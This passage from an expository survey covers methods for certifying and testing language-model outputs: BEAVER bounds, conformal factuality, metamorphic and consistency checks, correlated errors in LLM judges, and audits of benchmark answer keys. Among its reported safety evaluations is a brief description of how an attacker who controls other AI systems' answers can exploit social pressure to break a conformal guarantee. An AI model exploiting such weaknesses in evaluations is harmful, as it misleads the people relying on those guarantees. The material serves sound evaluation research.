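The Clopper-Pearson method assumes that the results are independent and come from the same distribution, and a hand-written test script can easily break that assumption. Chaudhary and colleagues designed the programming language Lumos to prevent this. A Lumos program defines a graph, a way to sample part of it, a way to turn the sample into a prompt, and the condition for passing. The system runs the program n times from the same starting state and computes the Clopper-Pearson interval from the results.

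In one example from Lumos, the graph contains questions that seek dangerous information, and links connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks three linked questions at random and asks them one after another in a single conversation. The model passes if a judge, which may be another language model, classifies all three responses as safe. Lumos requires that the judge keep no memory between runs and that its behaviour not change, so a language model used as a judge needs a fresh session for each run. The statistical bound depends on these requirements, but a judge can meet both and still make the same mistake in every session.

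Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to test models that interpret images for self-driving cars. They found with high confidence that Qwen-VL gives incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90 percent of the time in scenes with a right turn in rainy weather. Because this is a lower bound on failures, an oracle that rejects correct responses would make the model look worse than it is.

### BEAVER

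A language model that samples its tokens at random can answer the same prompt correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The knowledge-graph certificates use one response per prompt. The program BEAVER (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) instead calculates bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt passes an oracle. These bounds do not depend on a random sample.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. Each branch adds one text fragment, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the text so far. The oracle judges only finished responses. At any point, the bounds are

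lower bound = total probability of the finished responses that the oracle has accepted

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the finished responses that it has rejected

Suppose a user asks a model for the birth year of the woman who was born in 1846 but whose encyclopedia entry says 1847. The model first outputs "18" with probability 0.9, then "46" with probability 0.8 or "47" with probability 0.15, and then stops. The probability of "1846" is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and that of "1847" is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. If the oracle has the correct year, the probability of a correct answer lies between 0.72 and 1 − 0.135 = 0.865. The gap of 0.145 is the total probability of the outputs BEAVER has not yet explored. If the oracle uses the encyclopedia's year instead, the same probabilities give equally rigorous bounds of 0.135 and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

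At each step, BEAVER explores the most probable unfinished text. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all text above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. The search can stop at any time because the bounds are valid after every step.

Wadhwa and colleagues define an oracle as any deterministic, decidable function of the complete response. It can be a search for certain words, a program that analyses code, a trained classifier, or a language model that always gives the same verdict on the same text. The oracle need not be correct. They accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and write that "our guarantees are relative to the specification that it states". They add that other benchmarks rely on the same oracles, so unreliable oracles would undermine those too. The truth function for a single question would fit their definition if someone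 could write it down.

None of their three tasks concerns truth. They tested whether models reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus (a public collection of a failed company's emails), write insecure code, or produce toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, many of them designed to provoke violations, and responses of at most 16 or 32 text fragments. They called a prompt "risky" if the response passes with probability below 90 percent and "safe" otherwise. BEAVER left a prompt open if its bounds could not settle the matter:

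| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based verifier, with less than a quarter as many model runs. That verifier adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, rather than using the Clopper-Pearson method. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's lower and upper bounds on toxicity averaged 3.1 and 31.7 percent, a gap of almost 29 points, after about 600 runs per prompt. A Clopper-Pearson interval from 250 sampled responses would be at most 13 points wide, but it could take up to 8,000 runs and would have a 5 percent chance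 of being wrong.

Wadhwa and colleagues combined the two methods to cover a distribution of prompts. They drew prompts at random, ran BEAVER on each, and applied Clopper-Pearson to the number of risky prompts. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the privacy distribution were risky for each of the five models. Lumos can use BEAVER in the same way.

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks, even with a 70-billion-parameter model. But the number of possible responses grows rapidly with length, and at least 120 of the 300 code prompts remained unresolved for every model. For models that reason at length before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and applied BEAVER only to the answer that followed. BEAVER also needs the probability of every possible next fragment, so outsiders cannot use it on models that companies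 offer only through an online interface.

### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which changes the output itself until it meets a target. In their experiments, GPT-4 answers a question and splits the answer into claims. It also answers the question five more times, and each claim's score depends on how many of the new answers contain it. The system deletes claims that score below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

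People set the threshold using n questions for which they have labelled every claim in the model's answer. For each question i, let rᵢ be the lowest threshold at which no false claims remain, either there or at any higher threshold. To allow an error rate of α, sort these values and use the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 50 labelled questions and an error rate of 20 percent, this is the 41st smallest value. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled questions and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. The new question's own value is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places among the others. It is one of the lowest 41 with probability 41/51, or about 80.4 percent, and in that case the shortened answer contains no false claims.

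Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 30 to 80 percent when the system removed about half the claims. For questions people typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 points when the system removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it rose by a similar amount when the system removed only a tenth.

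An answer can pass because shortening it removed the part the user wanted. For example, GPT-4's biography of "John Estes" listed four people of that name, and the shortened version kept only the blues guitarist.

The guarantee is an average over questions. An overall rate of 80 percent could mean 95 percent for well-known people and 20 percent for obscure ones, if four in five questions are about well-known people. The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of labelled questions. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it. Across splits, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the number of test questions was small.

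The method works with any oracle that returns yes or no for each claim, so its guarantee also needs the correction for outputs the oracle falsely accepts. Mohri and Hashimoto checked the claims themselves, using Google, after finding extensive errors in paid workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as acceptable.

Some systems withhold the whole answer instead. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sets separate limits on how often a model gives wrong answers and how often it answers unanswerable questions, and checks both with exact binomial bounds. At 90 percent confidence, four of five small models could meet a 15 percent limit on answering unanswerable questions. Wrong answers were harder to control, even with a limit of 50 percent. In another test, one model answered 8 of 77 questions that rested on a false assumption, or about 10 percent, but it did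 not meet the 15 percent limit because, with so few questions, the upper bound on its rate was 18 percent.

### When later questions differ from the labelled ones

Exchangeability fails if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the labelled set, or if developers change the model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compares thresholds set using Mohri and Hashimoto's original claims with those set using claims from the same source as the test data, and finds that the filtering is not robust to this difference in source.

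*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tests a related method on problems different from those used to set its threshold. The method keeps the opening steps of a chain of reasoning and cuts off the rest before the risk of an error becomes too high. The study set the threshold on arithmetic problems, with a target error rate of 5 percent. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, the error rate was 14.8 percent. Restoring the guarantee requires labelled examples from the new setting.

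The guarantee can break even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines what happens when developers set the threshold while a model answers alone, then let it read other AI systems' answers before giving its own. Social pressure from those answers changes how the model scores the options, and an attacker who controls the answers can exploit this to break the guarantee.

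## Experiments that check outputs against each other

Most of the guarantees so far depend on an oracle that judges each output separately. A tester without one can still ask a model related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. If a model outputs 56,088 for 123 × 456 and 56,188 for 456 × 123, the tester knows without multiplying that at least one answer is false.

### Metamorphic relations

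*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) turned this idea into a general method of testing software. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, it is hard to check that no shorter route exists. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The paper gives a faulty program that sometimes replaces a short distance with a longer one. For one pair of points it returns 34, which looks plausible, but swapping the points gives a different distance and reveals the error.

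A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. It links the correct outputs for two or more related inputs, and for two inputs it has the form

Rᵢ(x, x′) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x), f(x′))

If inputs x and x′ are related by Rᵢ, their outputs must be related by Rₒ. For a program that computes sines, *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the rule sin(x) = sin(π − x), which a tester can check without knowing either value. Rₒ can also be a relation other than equality. For instance, adding a word to a web search should never increase the number of results.

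Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness. The relation does not include the truth function T, so nobody has to label any answers. One relation can therefore check any number of automatically generated tests, as Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*. In the region of three-digit multiplications, the rule that swapping the two numbers leaves the product unchanged covers 404,550 pairs of prompts.

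### Proving a relation over a region

A verifier can also try to prove a metamorphic relation for every pair of inputs at once:

∀x, x′: Rᵢ(x, x′) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x), f(x′))

This property concerns two runs of the network, so the verifier analyses two identical copies side by side. The combined network takes (x, x′) and returns (f(x), f(x′)). Rᵢ is the precondition and Rₒ is the postcondition. Local robustness is the special case in which x is a fixed reference input.

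The network g(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) is a small example. To verify the relation g(x) = g(−x), the verifier gives x to the first copy and −x to the second, and must prove that their outputs are always equal. Both copies return x when x is positive and −x when x is negative, so a single split at zero completes the proof. The proof doesn't require a specification of what g should compute.

A second copy doubles the number of nodes but can increase the verifier's work by far more. If a verifier has to consider both states of each of 20 nodes, it faces up to 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. With two copies, it faces up to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

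For language models, someone also has to write Rᵢ as a formula. This is easy for a template in which two numbers swap places. Nobody has a formula for "x′ is a paraphrase of x", so a verifier could only use a list of known paraphrases or a rule that generates some of them.

### Consistent falsehoods

Even if engineers overcame these difficulties and proved that several relations held throughout a region, the answers could still be false. To see why, let t(q) be 1 if the true answer to a yes-or-no question q is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", and let s be a system that gets every question wrong, so that s(q) = 1 − t(q).

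- The paraphrase relation requires the same answer to two questions q and q′ that mean the same. Since t(q) = t(q′), it follows that s(q) = s(q′), and s passes.
- The negation relation requires opposite answers to q and its negation ¬q. Since t(¬q) = 1 − t(q), it follows that s(¬q) = t(q) = 1 − s(q), and s passes again.

A rule about "and" excludes the system s, which answers "no" when asked whether Paris is in France, "yes" when asked whether Madrid is in France, and "yes" when asked whether both cities are in France. The third answer contradicts the first.

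But many other false systems remain. Suppose a region covers n basic statements that are logically independent of one another, together with questions that combine them using "not", "and" and "or". A system could label each basic statement true or false arbitrarily and answer the combined questions to match, without breaking any rule of logic. There are 2ⁿ such sets of answers, and only one is correct. For 20 statements, that leaves 1,048,575 consistent sets with at least one falsehood.

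Relations that include knowledge about the world, such as "nobody dies before being born", rule out some of these accounts. But if every relation also holds in some possible world that differs from the actual one, a system that describes that world passes every check. A violation proves that at least one of the compared answers is false, but proving that there are no violations does not show which of the remaining accounts the system gives.

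Suppose a woman's encyclopedia entry wrongly gives her birth year as 1847, and a model outputs the same year. It can also output that she turned 50 in 1897 and that a sister born in 1845 was two years older. These outputs are consistent with each other, so a tester needs a fact from elsewhere to expose the mistake, such as a baptism record from 1846. Testers can take such facts from a database, as the tool Drowzee does, but they then depend on the database.

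How much a known answer helps depends on the subject. Suppose a verifier proves two relations for a system f that multiplies whole numbers from 1 to 999:

f(a, b) = f(b, a)

f(a, b + c) = f(a, b) + f(a, c), whenever b + c is at most 999

By the second relation, f(a, b) = b × f(a, 1). By the first, f(a, 1) = f(1, a), which the second relation makes equal to a × f(1, 1). Together they give

f(a, b) = a × b × f(1, 1)

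A system that doubles every product satisfies both relations, so satisfying them does not prove that a system's answers are true. But if a tester also confirms that the system answers 1 to "What is 1 times 1?", all 998,001 answers must be correct. No comparable rules connect the birth years of different people, so confirming one gives a tester almost no evidence about the others.

### How many wrong answers the relations expose

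A model's mistakes need not be consistent with each other, so a relation between outputs might still catch most of them. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how many such relations catch. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36, including ones that paraphrase the text, swap characters or add an irrelevant sentence. They tested three models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2) on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two entities in a text.

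A companion paper on their software, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), describes a typical failure. GPT-4o was given a passage stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked what geological features glaciers form. The answer isn't in the passage, and the model correctly replied "unknown". After the program added random spaces to the text, the model replied "cirque".

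Across 561,267 groups of related inputs, the relations failed in 18 percent of cases on average. Rates for individual relations ran from 0 to 80 percent. The datasets also came with correct answers for the original inputs, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two kinds of oracle:

| Answer to the original input | Relation held | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 53% | about 11% |
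| Wrong | about 27% | about 10% |

These figures are rounded averages, so they don't add up to exactly 100 percent, and the two violation figures add up to slightly more than 18. The original answer was wrong in about 37 percent of the groups, and in about 10 percent it was wrong and the relation was violated, so a single relation flagged roughly a quarter of the wrong answers. For questions about a passage, it flagged only about one in eight. Cho and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer to the original input often leads to a similar wrong answer to the altered one.

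In the 11 percent of groups where the original answer was correct but the relation failed, the answer to the altered input was probably wrong. A test that used only the original questions would have missed these cases.

Three of the researchers also checked a sample of violations by hand (937 according to the paper's introduction, 967 according to its results section). About 62 percent of these were real faults. Most false alarms arose because the program had changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a rule for adding spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Others came from comparing outputs, for instance when the software failed to recognise that two differently worded replies both meant "unknown". The share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 percent, depending on the relation and task.

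False alarms are also a problem for verification. If Rᵢ pairs two questions with different correct answers, like those about painkillers and wine, a counterexample may consist of two true answers, and a proof that the property holds guarantees that at least one answer is false.

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by transforming formulas instead of words. In each test, the model being tested must judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises, contradicts them, or does neither. Their program applies a rule of logic to the formal version of a test, and a language model translates the result back into English. For example, "all birds can fly" may become "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Twenty such relations cover changes to formulas, names, premises and conclusions.

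Zhou and colleagues checked 360 of the 4,613 violations and found five false reports, or about 1.4 percent. GPT-5.4 screened the translations first, and people then examined the 54 it flagged as suspicious. Any bad translations that GPT-5.4 missed would raise the false-report rate, but the rate is still likely to be far below the 38 percent in the earlier study.

They ran 3,091 pairs of tests on six models. The puzzles had known answers, which makes it possible to calculate what the relations missed:

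| Model | Pairs that violated a relation | Pairs with the same wrong answer twice | Wrong original answers that a violation exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.8% | 18.2% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 | 25.4% | 22.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.7% | 19.6% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 22.1% | 21.7% | 29% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.4% | 13.9% | 50% |

The relations exposed between 29 and 50 percent of the wrong original answers, even though false reports were rare. Replacing meaningful names with abstract symbols caused violations in about a third of pairs, as did rewording the conclusion without changing its logic, for example by adding "or five times five equals one". Changes such as reordering or repeating the premises caused violations in only 16 percent.

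The results for GPT-5.2 also show that violations can fall without hidden errors falling. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, violations fell from 26.8 to 18.6 percent. The accuracy of the original answers rose by only two points, to 75.3 percent, and pairs with the same wrong answer twice became slightly more common, at 18.2 percent. With this prompt, the relations exposed only 27 percent of the wrong original answers.

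### Forecasts, where no answer exists yet

Consistency checks are most useful when nobody can supply the answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) studies systems whose individual decisions people cannot grade. One is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Even a novice can see that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, if castling is no longer possible. The engine rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and rotating the board changed its rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of 200,000 random positions of this type. In each of those cases, at least one of the two ratings must have been wrong, though the check doesn't reveal which.

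Forecasts can be checked the same way. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on rules of this kind and called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model strongly violated the negation rule on 10.9 percent of questions and the paraphrase rule on 12.5 percent. For Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, the figure was 58.8 percent. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

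Reducing a model's violations of one rule didn't reduce its violations of the others. When GPT-4 was prompted to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9 percent, but strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose to 17.3 percent and those of Bayes' rule to 68.6 percent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts violations of ten such rules on a common scale by calculating how much money a trader could make from an inconsistent forecaster. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 60 percent to both "the bill will pass" and "the bill will not pass", and buys bets at those prices. A trader can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the bill passes and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens,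 for a profit of 20 cents.

Their actual measure uses a market in which prices adjust as people trade. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p + q = 1. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, it is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

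They then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes had since become known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). More inconsistent forecasters generally had higher, and therefore worse, scores. Over all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The best single predictor was the rule that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation rule they were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that broke this rule more tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions.

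Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall correlation arises because stronger models are better at both forecasting and staying consistent. To test whether consistency itself improves forecasts, they built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the forecasts to remove the trader's profit. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the program used, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

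A forecaster that always says 50 percent passes the paraphrase and negation checks. It fails the rule about P and Q, because it gives "both P and Q" a probability of 0.5 when the rule requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A varied set of rules is therefore harder to satisfy without knowing anything. But the earlier argument about consistent accounts also applies to probabilities. A forecaster with coherent but badly mistaken beliefs about the economy passes every check and is still wrong about unemployment.

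The scores may still help compare forecasters long before outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028.

### A second system as the oracle

A tester can also ask several systems the same question and compare the answers. Davis and Weyuker proposed this for software in *Pseudo-Oracles for Non-Testable Programs* (1981). A pseudo-oracle is a second program, written separately to meet the same specification. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, although it may be the pseudo-oracle's. Agreement is a reason to trust the outputs only to the extent that the two programs tend to fail on different inputs.

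Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Individual versions rarely failed, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than if their failures had been independent.

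The effect of shared failures is easy to calculate. Suppose one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, another accepts a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10 percent of false claims, a second accepts 5 percent, and their errors are independent, only 0.5 percent of false claims are accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5 percent. At worst, it is 5 percent, because the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts and so exposes none of the second's mistakes.

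Language models learn from overlapping text, which is a reason to expect them to share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared errors on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

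Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so part of this agreement would arise even between models with nothing in common. But a model used to check another will miss any error they share, whatever the reason they share it. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

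Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether separate claims were true, and adjusted the thresholds so that no model could agree with another just by saying "yes" to nearly everything. On average, two models both accepted 13.3 percent of the false claims. They also tried probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, the figure fell to 9.1 percent because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were just as correlated as those in the models' text answers.

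Choosing models from different families helped little. With the same probes, it lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. That share varied much more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5 to 29 percent.

Combining a second system with a negation check catches some of these shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and this can be detected without knowing which claim is true. But if both accept "61 is larger than 72" and reject "61 is smaller than 72", the check can't distinguish them from two models that are both right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no number of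 unlabelled verdicts is enough to determine how often this happens, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" within any pair would leave the recorded verdicts unchanged.

In three of the datasets, typically 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check on pairs could certify only 2 to 11 percent as false. The check also works less well on models that rarely contradict themselves, because almost all of their errors produce no contradiction.

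### Panels and judges

Larger panels of models can also agree on wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, compares 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

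A standard formula for averages shows how quickly extra members stop helping. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then n judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges count as two. Adding more can never bring the total above 1/ρ, or about 2.3. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models did carry only about two votes' worth of independent information.

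Developers often use one model to judge another, so errors the two models share become errors in the score. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer to nine of those 15. The judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct, four more than its true score of 60.

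Now suppose a stronger model is right on 90 questions. It and the judge get the same 76 questions right and the same six wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to four of those six. The model's score is 76 + 4 = 80, ten points too low, because the judge accepts four wrong answers but rejects the 14 correct answers that only the stronger model gives. Kim and colleagues found both patterns in real leaderboard data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

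Real judges usually see the answer they are grading, and some can look things up or run code, so their errors may differ from those of a fixed answer key. Gorbett and colleagues suspect errors are more correlated when one model grades another's text than when both judge the same fixed claims. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge-model pair's error rate on questions with known answers.

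## Stored answers: audits of human labels and knowledge bases

To measure how often a judge is wrong, a tester needs questions with known answers. These can come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with answers written down by people, or from a knowledge base such as Wikidata, a free store of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Either can serve as an oracle that accepts any answer matching the record, even when the record is wrong.

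### Errors in answer keys

Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They asked outsiders to check samples of it and estimated that 2 to 6 percent of the questions lacked the unambiguous, uncontroversial answer they had aimed for.

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short questions, mostly about obscure facts. *HalluLens* (2025) says each should have a single answer that is supported by evidence and does not change over time. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000. They dropped most of the questions for reasons unrelated to errors, such as near-duplicates and an excess of questions about dates. When 1,218 were left, they checked the stored answers against the cited web pages and the answers of AI models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources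 disagreed, and 44 whose sources did not all support the stored number to within 5 percent. These 145 questions were 12 percent of those checked. They also corrected the answers to some of the questions they kept.

The error rate in the original set is probably lower. Haas and colleagues wanted a hard test, so when choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly according to the key. This favors questions with a wrong key, because a model that knows the right answer to such a question is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model knows the right answer to 80 percent of all questions. It disagrees with the key on 190 of the 950 questions with a correct key, and on all 50 of the others unless it happens to make the same mistake as the key. If the tester keeps only these 240 questions, 21 percent of them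 have a wrong key, up from 5 percent in the full set. With a model that knows 95 percent of the answers, the share rises to about half.

The same effect applies to a much harder benchmark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from specialists and rejected any that leading models could already answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, which judged about 29 percent of those answers to be incorrect or misleading based on published research. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. The organisers later ran their own check and found 18 percent, or 25 percent with a different way of counting disagreement among experts.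 All these figures are percentages of answers that are disputed, since a paper that contradicts the answer key may itself be wrong.

In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the exam's questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question, about metal fatigue, requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chooses it is marked wrong however well it reasons.

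In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house reviewers made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the others that seemed fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were left undecided. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. About half of the questions that failed the first check had valid answers. In mathematics, most of the remaining answers were wrong, whereas in physics, engineering and the humanities the experts usually could not decide whether they were right.

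Zhai and colleagues then compared models' accuracy, in percent, on the original and revised exams, using only the text questions. The last two columns cover the questions whose wording or answer the revision changed:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
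| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

These figures imply that the revision changed the wording or answer of just over a quarter of the questions, assuming scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same. Some of the changes only repaired notation. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28, so much of its apparent overconfidence on them came from faults in the exam.

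A wrong answer key mostly penalises models that are right. The true answer is marked wrong, while a false answer is marked right only if the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. On an obscure physics problem, that is unlikely unless the model learned from the key or its source.

Auditors have to make judgement calls too. One exam question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the rate at which the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original key gave a rate of less than 1, because drafting and checking use slightly different calculations on the chip, and rounding makes their probabilities differ. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, because the algorithm compares two probabilities that are identical in theory. Either answer is defensible,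 depending on whether the question is about the algorithm or a program running on real hardware.

Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors often use models to find the suspicious ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to judge the examples in several fact-checking datasets, and the researchers then examined the suspected errors themselves. But if a label reflects a misconception that all four models share, nobody reviews the example.

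### Why labels do not cover a region

A perfect answer key would still cover only the questions in it. If the key contains the pairs (x₁, y₁), ..., (xₙ, yₙ), the oracle is

D(xᵢ, y) = 1 if y matches yᵢ, and 0 if it does not

For any other input, D is undefined. A tester can simply run the model on the n listed questions, so a verifier adds nothing.

SimpleQA has 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Colombia has about 1,100 municipalities, so the answer key covers roughly a tenth of the natural region "In what year was this municipality founded?" Knowing that Motavita dates from 1816 does not help anyone check the answer for Turbo, which dates from 1840. Haas and colleagues removed some of these questions because they were so similar. That makes sense in a test of general knowledge, but anyone specifying the region would want all 119 labels and about 1,000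 more.

Image verifiers assume that inputs close to a labeled image share its label. That assumption does not carry over to the founding dates of towns, because towns with similar names have unrelated founding dates. Labels for a random sample of towns would support a statistical bound on the system's error rate, but would not show whether its answer for any other town is true.

Even for a single question, someone has to decide which outputs match the label. The revised SimpleQA gives the longitude of Lilongwe as 33.7738 but accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. When Haas and colleagues wrote such ranges for the numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on a 100-point scale, with no change to the model. According to another stored answer, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913. One response gave three a minute, or 180 an hour,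 and the original automatic grader was inconsistent in its verdicts on answers of this kind.

### Questions built from stored facts: Drowzee

A knowledge base comes closer to a truth function for a region, because a single query can look up the same kind of fact for every person or town in it. The statistical certificates based on knowledge graphs use this property. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Drowzee*, also use logic to combine stored facts into new ones. Their tool works in five steps:

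1. It extracts facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata in the form relation(subject, object), such as place_of_birth(Barack Obama, Honolulu). Li and colleagues collected 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 people, places and other subjects.
2. It derives new facts using inference rules written in Prolog, a programming language for logic. For example, if A was influenced by B, then B influenced A.
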